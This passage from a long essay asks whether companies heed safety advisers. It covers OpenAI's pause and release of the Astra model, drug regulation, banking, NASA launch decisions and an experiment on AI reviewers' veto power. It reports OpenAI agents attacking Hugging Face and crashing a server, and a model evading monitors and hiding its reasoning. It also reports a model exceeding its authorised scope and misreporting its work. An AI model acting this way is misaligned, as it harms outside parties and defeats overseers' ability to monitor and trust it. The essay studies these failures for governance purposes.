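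This was a partial pause. Some training and testing of Astra continued because it already met the requirements, while many other tasks waited. The pause fell short of the halt that the *Preparedness Framework* required for a Critical model, but OpenAI could answer that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical and was specifying safeguards as it went.

OpenAI had also stopped some training for a different reason. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and held back its largest planned run until August 28. The company said this was very costly and delayed its research. Its new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026),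 OpenAI maintained that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. Either way, the company accepted a commercial cost to be more careful.

It is still unknown who made these decisions. OpenAI published four posts about Astra's safety between August 7 and the release on September 3, all of which use "we" without naming an adviser or a decision-maker. Under the company's formal process, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and Altman would have decided, with the SSC able to stop the release. If the SSC insisted on the delay over Altman's objections, the case is good evidence for giving a committee a veto. If Altman accepted the advisory group's recommendation straight away, it is evidence that advice can be enough. If Altman ordered the pause before anyone recommended it, the case provides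 little evidence about either.

The outcome does show that the people who urged caution in August were right about the model. OpenAI paused because Astra might have Critical capability, and three weeks of further testing showed that it did. The September decision to clear it is harder to assess. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to try. Whoever cleared the model was therefore relying partly on monitors with a known weakness. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, however, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

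Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its account of these alignment tests. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and explained which tests it had built after training the model. These caveats should have made a careful reader somewhat less confident. If the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive knew about them before September 1, they made an informed decision to accept the risk. If the staff thought of them only afterwards, the advice was incomplete, and a second reader of the same report would probably also have missed what it left out.

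Later in September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained why, which suggests that safety staff at least supported the decision. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed who recommended the decision or who made it.

This case does not clearly show safety advice prevailing over profit, because a chief executive who cared only about revenue might also have held the model back. The model strayed outside its authorised scope and did not report its work properly, and customers would have disliked both faults. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people. Astra came closer to that in August, because its skill at finding security flaws was both valuable to customers and dangerous.

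### A warning that went no further

People much lower down in OpenAI made the decisions that came before the Hugging Face break-in. On June 27, the staff responding to the agents' suspicious activity advised that stopping the cybersecurity evaluation "was not required", and it continued. On July 4, according to Not For Private Gain, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face followed that month, and OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were behind it. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

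The responders gave the advice in June, and the teams running the evaluations seem to have made the decisions. There is no public sign that the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC considered whether to stop.

The outcome in this case shows that the advice was wrong, but not whether it was unreasonable at the time. One OpenAI employee admitted that related incidents had been "happening for a while", so the responders may have seen many alerts that came to nothing. If one such alert in 50 leads to a serious break-in, stopping every time is worthwhile as long as a break-in costs more than 49 needless stops. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. On that cost alone, stopping is worthwhile if each needless stop costs less than about $80,000 to $300,000. Halting one evaluation for a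 day may well cost less than that, and the experts' estimate excludes the harm to Hugging Face and the two weeks of lost training. The responders should therefore probably have recommended a stop, even if break-ins were fairly rare.

OpenAI's automatic monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these evaluations, so the records they would have produced were missing. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. That assumption was a shared error, and such errors make a second judge less useful. If the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the evaluation in June, it would have lacked the same records as everyone else.

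Giving senior decision-makers more power would not have solved this problem. Suppose a committee hears about only one in ten dangerous activities and stops 80% of those, or 8% of the total. Perfect judgement and an absolute veto would raise that to 10%, while doubling the share it hears about would raise it to 16%.

OpenAI's monitors now page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses what was apparently the default in June, when the responders needed a reason to stop the evaluation. The new rule is a big improvement for emergencies because the people who get the alarm can act on it without finding a more senior decision-maker. But OpenAI's description of the rule does not mention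 telling the SSC. If the same team paused the same kind of activity five times in a month, the committee would need some other way of finding out.

The organisation of OpenAI's safety staff also changed soon after the attack, though OpenAI denies the Financial Times report that it disbanded its Preparedness team. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) published the denial above the original story and acknowledged that he had not asked OpenAI for comment beforehand. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

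The two accounts agree that separate senior people now handle separate risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI adds that all of them report to Jain. The accounts differ mostly over whether this arrangement still counts as a team. The practical worry is that nobody below Jain sees all the risks together. The June activity involved hacking skill, whether the agents would stay within their instructions, and the security of OpenAI's own computers, and a specialist in any one of these could have found it unremarkable. However, specialists who work inside the research teams may hear about problems earlier than a separate group would. The reorganisation came too late to have caused the June mistake, and it is not yet clear whether it makes a similar one more likely.

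### How much weight the cases can bear

The cases differ in how they became public as well as in what happened.

| Case | Who decided | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft | Journalism and trial testimony |
| Axon's Taser drones, 2022 | The chief executive | The company's announcement and the advisers' protest |
| ChatGPT's adult mode, 2025–26 | Altman announced it; OpenAI has not named who shelved it | The company's announcement and press reports |
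| Google's external council, 2019 | Google's management | The company's announcements and a staff petition |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | OpenAI's board, which then backed down | The board's announcement, journalism and trial testimony |
| Two formal delays at OpenAI, by May 2026 | The SSC asked and management agreed | Trial testimony |
| Pause and clearance of GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Not disclosed | OpenAI's announcements |
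| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Not disclosed | OpenAI's statements to the press |
| Continuing the evaluation before the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Apparently the responders and the teams running it | OpenAI's investigation, after the victim came forward |

Most of the failures became public because somebody sued, resigned or suffered an attack. Accounts of caution came mainly from the company that had been cautious, except for the two formal delays, which might never have become public without Musk's lawsuit. The numbers of known failures and successes therefore depend heavily on who had a reason to talk.

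The public record can mislead in either direction. Suppose one company's advisers object 100 times and the company accepts 90 of the objections. If five of the ten overrulings become public but only three of the 90 acceptances do, outsiders will conclude that the company usually ignores its advisers. Suppose another company accepts only 50 of 100 objections, publicises ten of those acceptances, and keeps all but one of its 50 overrulings secret. Outsiders will think much better of it than of the first company.

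Even a complete list of objections would omit some effects of advice. A product team that expects the Safety Advisory Group to reject its plan may fix the plan first or never submit it, which is a success for the group. An adviser may also fail to object because they expect to lose, and the record would show no objection in that case either.

Seven of the nine cases involve OpenAI, but Musk's lawsuit put its staff and directors under oath, and nothing similar has happened to most of its rivals. The count therefore does not show whether OpenAI handles advice better or worse than other companies. Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded a "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, which contributes no cases. The cases from Axon and Google are only loosely comparable, because those boards dealt with broad ethical questions rather than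 evidence about whether a particular AI model could cause a catastrophe.

A single case can still prove that something is possible. Microsoft's test in India proves that a company can skip a review it helped to design, and Altman's return proves that directors with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive can be unable to make the dismissal last. Estimating how often companies overrule their advisers would require a sample of objections chosen without regard to their outcomes. If the true rate were about 10%, roughly 35 objections would be needed to estimate it to within ten percentage points. OpenAI may well have enough internal records to do this. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose, in its first annual report on its mission, when and how the SSC had required safeguards or held up a model.

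Even that count would not show whether the advisers were right. For a delayed or withheld model, the best available check is to keep testing it to see whether the feared problem is real, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking ability in August. The company could do the same with GPT-6.1 Astra and publish the results. It could also have outside testers examine some of the models its advisers approved, without telling the testers which ones had worried the Safety Advisory Group. If they found as many serious problems in the models that had not worried the group as in those that had, the chief executive would learn little from the group's worries.

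## What drug regulation, banking and spaceflight show

AI companies have disclosed too few decisions for outsiders to estimate how often the companies follow advice or how often the advice is right. Some older fields have longer records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its advisers' votes, researchers have compared how large banks organise risk management, and investigators have reconstructed several of NASA's launch decisions in detail.

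### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. Before deciding, it can put questions to an advisory committee, made up mostly of outside medical and scientific experts, along with representatives of patients, consumers or industry. The committee normally meets in public and votes. The FDA doesn't have to ask for a vote or follow it.

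*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared committee votes at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's later actions. The agency went against the committee in 22% of cases. In 62 of these it was stricter than the committee, usually by not approving a new product the committee favoured, and in 21 it was more lenient.

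When the FDA went against its advisers, it tended to leave things as they were, which kept new products off the market but old ones on it. It was therefore not simply more cautious than they were. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019) reports that 27 of the meetings were about safety measures for products already on sale, such as a new warning or a withdrawal. The FDA went against 13 of those votes, and in 12 of those cases a year passed without the FDA taking a step the committee wanted.

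Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings about prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88%. But in most disagreements over new drugs, the FDA was now more lenient than its committee. The date of measurement explains much of the difference.

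| When measured | Not approved despite a positive vote | Approved despite a negative vote |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 new drugs | 8 of 66 |
| November 2022, leaving out votes that a second vote replaced | 5 of 147 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, the FDA was the stricter party in 73% of these disagreements, close to the 75% that Zhang and colleagues found. The FDA later approved many of the drugs it had first refused. Companies whose drugs had received a negative vote could also collect more evidence and try again. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

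An approval after a negative vote does not always overrule the advisers. The FDA clearly did overrule them in 2019, when it approved the cancer drug selinexor before the results of a trial they had voted to wait for. The case of camizestrant, AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug, is less clear. A committee voted 6 to 3 against it in April 2026, and AstraZeneca then supplied further analyses at the FDA's request, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote*. When the FDA approved the drug in September, it had more evidence than the committee had seen.

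An AI company that counts how often it overrules its safety group will face the same difficulty. If the group objects to a model in March and the company releases a retrained version in June, the group may no longer object to the version that customers get. The company can find out by asking the group again. The FDA rarely asks its committees again. Daval and colleagues found only eight votes on a question that a committee had already voted on.

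### Agreement, influence and later harm

The FDA may agree with its committees 88% of the time because the committees persuade it, because the advisers are good at predicting what it already plans to do, or because it sets up the meetings to favour the answer it wants. Daval and colleagues mention all three possibilities, but their data cannot distinguish between them.

Even two judges who never hear each other's views can agree this often. Committees voted for about 69% of the new drugs they considered. If FDA officials judging on their own also favoured 69%, the two groups would agree 57% of the time if their judgements were unrelated, and 88% of the time if the correlation were 0.72. A correlation that high is plausible for experts who read the same clinical trials.

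Measuring the vote's influence requires knowing what the officials would have done without it. Laboratory experiments on advice record each participant's first estimate before they receive advice. An AI company could similarly have its chief executive write down a provisional decision before reading the safety group's recommendation. After 50 releases, the company would know how often the group had changed the chief executive's mind, though writing down a decision might make the chief executive more reluctant to change it.

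It is harder to study whether the advice was right. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reports that 71 of the 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a major safety problem, meaning a withdrawal, a prominent "black box" warning or an announcement of new risks. No study appears to compare such problems in drugs with positive and negative votes. Such a study would need a large sample. If the votes were unrelated to safety, about six of the 20 drugs that won approval after a negative vote in Daval and colleagues' study would be expected to have such a problem, and chance alone could easily produce any number from three to ten.

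The results of such a study would also be hard to interpret. Doctors may watch a controversial drug more closely and so find more of its side effects. A drug can also have serious side effects and still be worth approving, and committees sometimes vote against drugs that seem safe but don't seem to work. The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm won approval in June 2021 although its committee had judged the evidence of benefit insufficient, and its maker discontinued it in January 2024, according to BioSpace's *5 Accelerated Approvals Gone Wrong*. The discontinuation is consistent with the committee's view, but companies also drop effective drugs that sell badly.

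### When the regulator stops asking

The FDA has changed how often it asks for advice much more than how often it follows that advice. Drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6% of those approved in 2021. Even if the FDA followed every vote, committees that reviewed 6% of the drugs could change at most 6% of the decisions. The committees may still review the hardest cases, but the FDA judges which cases are hard.

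BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, which counted seven advisory committee meetings in 2025 and three FDA decisions against the committee's vote, two approvals and one rejection. The rate was 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, but the increase could be due to chance. At the old rate, three or more of seven decisions would go against the vote about 9% of the time.

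In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, called advisory committee meetings on individual drugs redundant and a lot of work. He soon seemed to retreat from this, but no committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and April 30, 2026, according to McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. The FDA's commissioner left in May. Committees reviewed two more treatments in late July, and on September 30 the FDA (2026) began recruiting nationwide to fill committee vacancies, calling the committees a "cornerstone" of its process. The committees' role shrank and began to recover within about a year as the agency's leaders changed. An AI safety group whose review is optional would be similarly exposed to changes in leadership.

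A panel's advice also depends on who its members are. Fidler's *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, despite a lack of solid evidence that they were safe or useful. Wider use was a goal of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s political movement. With a vote that close, a few different members could have changed the result. HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026) describes a study of nearly 240 meetings. In about 40% of them, at least one patient or consumer representative had active ties to an advocacy group funded by drug companies. In one drug review in ten, the money came from the maker of the drug under review.

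Zhang and colleagues found that committee members' conflicts of interest did not make the FDA more likely to disagree with a committee. That is only mildly reassuring, because a conflict could sway both the committee and an agency that trusts it.

### Risk officers and bank losses

A bank's chief risk officer resembles an AI company's safety staff more closely than an FDA committee does. The officer works for the business, assesses risks that colleagues want to take, and may report to the chief executive or directly to the board.

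In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) used hand-collected data on the 74 largest listed bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) in the United States to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. In the final version of the paper, they found that companies with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, better operating results and share returns, and less tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses). From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with less tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

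Who the risk officer reports to also seems to matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied up to 372 US banks in 2007 and 2008. Share returns and returns on equity were significantly better at banks where the chief risk officer reported directly to the board than at those where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no clear relationship with performance, and some had a negative one. This fits the idea that independent directors achieve little unless someone who knows the business tells them about problems.

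The main reason for doubt is that nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random. A board that dislikes risk will probably appoint a strong risk officer, but it would also avoid dangerous loans even without one. Suppose half of 100 banks have cautious boards and half have bold ones. Of the cautious boards, 80% appoint a strong risk officer, and of the bold ones, 20% do. In a crisis, 10% of cautious banks and 40% of bold ones suffer heavy losses, whether or not they have a strong risk officer. Heavy losses will then hit 16% of the banks with strong risk officers and 34% of the others. A researcher who could not observe how cautious the boards were might conclude that strong risk officers roughly halve the risk of heavy losses.

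To address this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for each bank's size, profitability and other characteristics, including how closely the chief executive's pay depended on performance. They also compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of constant caution but can't fully remove the effect of caution that changes. If a bank replaces a bold chief executive with a careful one, who hires a strong risk officer and sells the riskiest loans, the index will rise as risk falls, even if the new officer does nothing. The bias could also run the other way. A bank that plans to take more risk may hire a strong risk officer to manage it, which would make strong officers look less useful than they are.

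The crisis results also come from a single crash that favored cautious banks, so the 372 banks provide much less evidence than they would if each had gone through a separate crisis. In a long boom, the bolder banks might have earned more for their shareholders. Ellul and Yerramilli's results for 1995 to 2010 partly address this concern, because those years also included good times.

Many later studies have asked whether it helps if directors themselves understand banking. A study of German banks found that those with more competent supervisory boards had lower losses in the crisis, and EconPol's *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024) describes the large international literature that followed. These studies support the general picture, but they don't retest the effect of a risk officer's reporting line. Competent directors may also choose to join careful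 banks, which could explain some of the difference in losses.

A legal requirement would allow a better test. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, makes a bank's board responsible for appointing and removing the chief risk officer. If some boards already did this before such a rule took effect and others had to start, researchers could compare how risk changed in the two groups of banks. The second group would have strengthened the risk officer's position because of the rule, not out of caution. The same method could work for AI if a law required safety officers to report to the board.

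### Columbia and the independent technical authority

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "broken safety culture" at NASA, in which cost and schedule had been taking priority over safety, according to Warwick in Flight International. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

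The board recommended an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's engineering standards. According to the list of its powers reproduced by Spaceflight Now, only the authority could grant waivers, which allow a flight to go ahead even though something does not meet a standard. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check independently whether a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost.

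This goes well beyond advice. A shuttle manager would need the authority's consent to fly with a substandard part, which amounts to a veto over exceptions. The power to decide what counts as an anomaly also matters, because managers who had seen foam fall off on many safe flights could come to regard it as normal.

The board based its recommendation on a close study of the loss of Columbia, with some comparison to the loss of Challenger in 1986. Investigators who start from a disaster nearly always find that somebody gave a warning, but people may have given similar warnings before many flights that went well. The investigation shows how warnings failed to reach or persuade the people in charge of Columbia, but it cannot show how many launches an independent authority would have stopped needlessly.

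### A launch over two recorded objections

Three years later NASA was preparing to launch Discovery on mission STS-121. About 20 senior officials voted at the final readiness review, and two voted no, according to Kestenbaum (2006) on NPR. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, were worried about 37 pieces of foam on the fuel tank, known as ice-frost ramps, which NASA had not managed to redesign in time. Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, explains that engineers had rated the danger from the ramps "probable/catastrophic". This meant loose foam would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights. No shuttle had flown with a system in that category before.

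Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, disagreed with the rating and approved the launch. He argued that the foam threatened the vehicle but not the crew, who could wait on the International Space Station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged. He also wanted to finish building the station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese added handwritten notes to the launch certificate saying that they were against flying but would not oppose the decision, because the crew had a way home. O'Connor said he had voted no partly so that someone at the highest level would have to decide.

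This procedure compares well with those in most of the cases from AI companies. The objectors put their views on record, Griffin heard them in person and gave public reasons for his decision, and everyone knew he was responsible. But he was also responsible for the schedule, and the Columbia board had wanted people without that responsibility to grant exceptions. The rescue plan also had a weakness, because the shuttle that would have fetched the crew had the same kind of foam ramps.

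Discovery flew in July and returned safely, which is almost no evidence about who was right. Suppose "probable" meant a 50% chance of at least one disaster in 100 flights, or about 0.7% per flight, while the launch's supporters thought the true risk was 0.1%. Even by the objectors' estimate, Discovery had a 99.3% chance of returning safely. Someone who thought before the launch that each side was equally likely to be right should have lowered the probability that the objectors were right only from 50% to 49.9% afterwards. The shuttle had about 17 flights left. If it had made them all safely with the same ramps, that probability would still have been 47%, and lowering it to 5% would have taken about 500 safe flights in a row. Losing Discovery would have raised the probability from 50% to 87%.

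Smaller events can settle such a dispute before a disaster does. The largest piece of ramp foam known to have come off in flight weighed about 0.09 pounds, and models predicted that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away. Engineers could test those models by measuring the foam lost on each flight.

### Starliner

In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the space station in Starliner, a new spacecraft that Boeing had built for NASA. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the craft could not move forward to dock. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. After weeks of dispute, NASA sent Starliner home empty that September, and the astronauts returned in another company's spacecraft in March 2025.

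The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the findings of a NASA investigation published in February 2026 and based partly on 66 interviews. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, but NASA accepted the risk before resolving the underlying problem. One root cause was NASA's hands-off approach, which left it knowing too little about the spacecraft. Another was Boeing's poor engineering of the system as a whole. The third was a culture that accepted more risk because NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months, about two thirds of the time, within six months of a planned launch date.

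The report also describes how hard it was to object. Some staff felt they had to prove the spacecraft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One person compared arguing against the optimists to "pushing a rock uphill". NASA also delayed classifying the flight as a mishap. Its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group, thought an early classification would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew would return.

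Yet the final decision was the cautious one, and the astronauts came home unharmed. During the empty return, another thruster failed, leaving Starliner with no backup for one direction of movement. Starliner still landed safely but, as with Discovery, the safe landing did not prove the critics wrong. The investigators judged the decisions by what people knew and how they argued, and found serious failures despite the good outcome.

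The investigators finished their report a month before Jared Isaacman, who presented the findings, became NASA administrator in December 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). That makes it less likely that the findings reflect the incentive a new leader has to blame the previous one. A bigger limitation is that people who recall a dispute after learning its outcome may remember their doubts as stronger than they were.

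### What carries over to AI companies

The three fields differ from AI companies in ways that affect how much each can teach them.

| | FDA | Large banks | NASA | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A regulator that does not sell the product | The business itself | The agency that runs the flights | The business itself |
| How often? | About 34 drug committee meetings a year, 2010–21 | Loans every day | About five shuttle flights a year before Columbia | A few major releases a year |
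| How do mistakes show? | Through side effects, often years later | Through losses, often in a downturn | Usually within one mission | Sometimes within days, but the cause may be hard to trace |
| Who could be harmed? | Patients who take the drug | Owners, creditors and sometimes the whole economy | Mainly the crew | Potentially thousands of people who never used the product |

Frequent decisions let a company learn whether advice is good. To tell an adviser who catches 80% of unsafe releases from one who catches 50%, a company would need to see roughly 15 to 20 unsafe releases. If it makes ten major releases a year and one in 20 is unsafe, that will take 30 to 40 years, by which time the models and the adviser will have changed. Companies could learn faster by pooling their records. Daval and colleagues were able to do this for drugs because the FDA publishes its votes. Smaller decisions,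 such as whether to stop an evaluation after an alert, would provide more cases.

AI companies may have one advantage, which is feedback. A bank may not discover its bad loans until the next recession, but an AI company can log what its models do and count near misses, much as NASA's engineers could measure loose foam. But this helps only if the company keeps those records, and OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Some harms will also never appear in a log, such as an attack that a criminal planned with a stolen copy of a model.

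The FDA's record is of limited use to an AI company because the FDA is an outside regulator. Its officials earn nothing from a drug's sales, while an AI company's chief executive has a large stake in a release and might therefore overrule safety advisers far more often than the FDA does, and for worse reasons. If Congress gave a federal agency the power to approve AI models, the FDA would become a much closer comparison, including in its freedom to stop consulting its advisers. For now, the bank studies are the nearest match on this point, since a risk officer also has to restrain a business from inside. But the researchers measured losses to the banks, and a structure that protects a company from its own mistakes may not prevent harm to outsiders. NASA's experience is also relevant because the agency judged the safety of its own flights.

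A decision-maker should be less willing to overrule an objection when the worst possible loss is greater. A drug regulator has to weigh patients whom a bad drug would harm against patients who would die waiting for a good one, so neither error is always worse. For most AI products the balance is similar or favours release. Caution matters more for a model that could help kill thousands of people, especially if the company publishes the weights and cannot withdraw them. O'Connor and Scolese accepted the launch of Discovery because the crew could survive even if their concerns about the foam were right. A chief executive who releases a model over the safety group's objection should be able to show a similar safeguard, such as a small group of vetted users and a tested way to shut off access.

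## Reviewing and deciding among AI agents

Researchers can save one AI agent's review of another's work and apply it hundreds of times under different rules. This separates the quality of the advice from the reviewer's power over the decision. It is close to rerunning the same decision with and without a veto, which a company cannot do with its release decisions.

In a common design, one agent proposes an answer or an action and a second agent reviews it. In a programming tool, for example, one model might write a code change and another check it for bugs. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five ways to combine agents and advises developers to start with the simplest one that could work. When a design includes a reviewer, someone has to decide what happens if the two agents disagree. The review could go back to the first agent as advice, stop the proposal, or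 replace it with another choice.

### The same reviews under two rules

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, compared two versions of the power to replace an agent's proposal. The agent had to choose one of seven options, first respecting a binding limit and then finding the best option within it. A reviewer saw the same information and the proposal, and filled in a form. The form asked for the figures that showed whether the proposal broke the limit, and for a recommended option with the same figures.

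In the first set of 96 tasks, the options were policies, and seven imaginary people each had an ideal policy. One of them was protected, so the chosen policy could not be too far from that person's ideal. The best policy was the permitted one with the smallest total distance from everyone's ideals. In the second set, also of 96 tasks, the options were portfolios of public projects. The best portfolio was the one with the greatest public benefit among those that stayed within a budget and reached enough of a protected group.

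Ali then applied each review under two rules. Under replacement authority, the reviewer's recommendation became the decision as long as the software could read it. Under the evidence rule, the recommendation took effect only if the form correctly showed that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement did not. Software checked the figures. The reviews were identical under both rules, so any difference in the result comes from the rule.

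Ali planted three proposals in every task: a correct one, which was the best option; a violating one, which broke the limit; and an improvable one, which respected the limit but was not the best option. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the final decision was the best option when the evidence rule took the place of replacement authority.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals | Violating proposals | Improvable proposals |
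|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policies | Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios | Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios | Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

The evidence rule leaves both correct and improvable proposals alone, so it could not do worse than replacement authority on correct proposals or better on improvable ones. The experiment measured the size of these effects. On the policy tasks, each model's reviewer spoiled 85 of the 96 correct proposals when it had replacement authority. On the portfolio tasks, Qwen spoiled 57 correct proposals but turned 49 of the 96 improvable portfolios into the best one, while Mistral spoiled 39 and turned 84 into the best one.

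Many of the spoiled decisions were second-best options that still respected the limit. Averaged over all three kinds of policy proposal, the evidence rule raised the share of decisions within the limit by only 1.0 percentage point for Mistral and 7.6 for Qwen. On portfolios, it raised the share by 4.2 points for Mistral and 28.5 for Qwen. Authority to replace proposals was therefore much more dangerous with Qwen, whose replacements often broke a limit that the original proposal had respected.

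### Which rule is better depends on the proposals

The overall effect of the evidence rule is an average of its effects on the three kinds of proposal, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall gain = (share correct × gain on correct) + (share violating × gain on violating) + (share improvable × gain on improvable).

Suppose Qwen reviews portfolios, and 70% of the proposals are correct, 10% violating and 20% improvable. The evidence rule then gains

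0.7 × 59.4 + 0.1 × (−2.1) + 0.2 × (−51.0) ≈ 31 percentage points.

If only 20% are correct, 10% are violating and 70% are improvable, it loses about 24:

0.2 × 59.4 + 0.1 × (−2.1) + 0.7 × (−51.0) ≈ −24.

The reviewer is equally good in both cases. Among portfolios that respect the limits, the evidence rule is better with Qwen if more than 46% of them are already the best choice, and with Mistral if more than 68% are. On the policy tasks, where the reviewers rarely improved anything, the thresholds are only 2.3% for Qwen and 6.6% for Mistral. So the case for letting a reviewer replace an agent's decisions weakens as the agent improves, unless the reviewer improves too.

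Testing a reviewer on equal numbers of each kind of portfolio could easily mislead a company. On such a mixture, the evidence rule gained 2.1 points with Qwen and lost 15.6 with Mistral, and the company could not tell from either figure what to expect from its own agents.

Ali also let the models make their own policy proposals. Of Qwen's 96 proposals, 8 were correct, 14 violating and 74 improvable. With replacement authority, the Qwen reviewer replaced 2 of the flawed proposals with the best policy but spoiled 7 of the 8 correct ones. Under the evidence rule, it fixed 1 and spoiled none. Mistral made only 4 correct proposals. Its reviewer spoiled all 4 but fixed 6 others, so replacement authority came out slightly ahead. Most of the improvable proposals were the protected person's favourite policy, which suggests that the models prioritised the first duty at the expense of the second. A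 different prompt could well have produced a different mix of proposals.

### A reviewer that can leave things alone

Reviewers were always asked for a recommendation on the form. They could name the original option, but being asked may have nudged them towards change. Ali therefore ran another test on 48 of the policy tasks, in which the reviewer had to choose explicitly between keeping the proposal, replacing it, and escalating it because the reviewer could not verify the comparison. The decision changed only if the reviewer chose to replace the proposal.

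| Result with replacement authority, out of 48 | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals spoiled | 0 | 48 |
| Violating proposals brought within the limit | 27 | 47 |
| Improvable proposals turned into the best option | 0 | 30 |
| Improvable proposals turned into violations | 0 | 5 |

With the new choice, Qwen no longer spoiled good proposals, but it intervened too little, keeping every improvable proposal and 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, three of them with options that broke the limit. Neither model escalated any cases. A company that relies on an AI reviewer to pass hard cases to a person should check that the reviewer actually does so.

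Adding the evidence rule would have saved all 48 of the correct proposals that Mistral spoiled. Among the improvable proposals, it would have prevented the 5 new violations but also 30 improvements. For those proposals alone, the rule is worthwhile if a violation is more than six times as bad as a missed improvement.

The models were small, and Ali ran them in compressed form on one Apple computer. Each model reviewed proposals for synthetic tasks with seven options and a known right answer. The evidence rule suits duties that software can check, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted actions. It would be much harder to apply to a question like whether a model's safeguards are adequate. It also depends on someone having chosen the right limit, since it will protect a decision that satisfies a badly chosen limit.

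### Do stronger models have the same problem?

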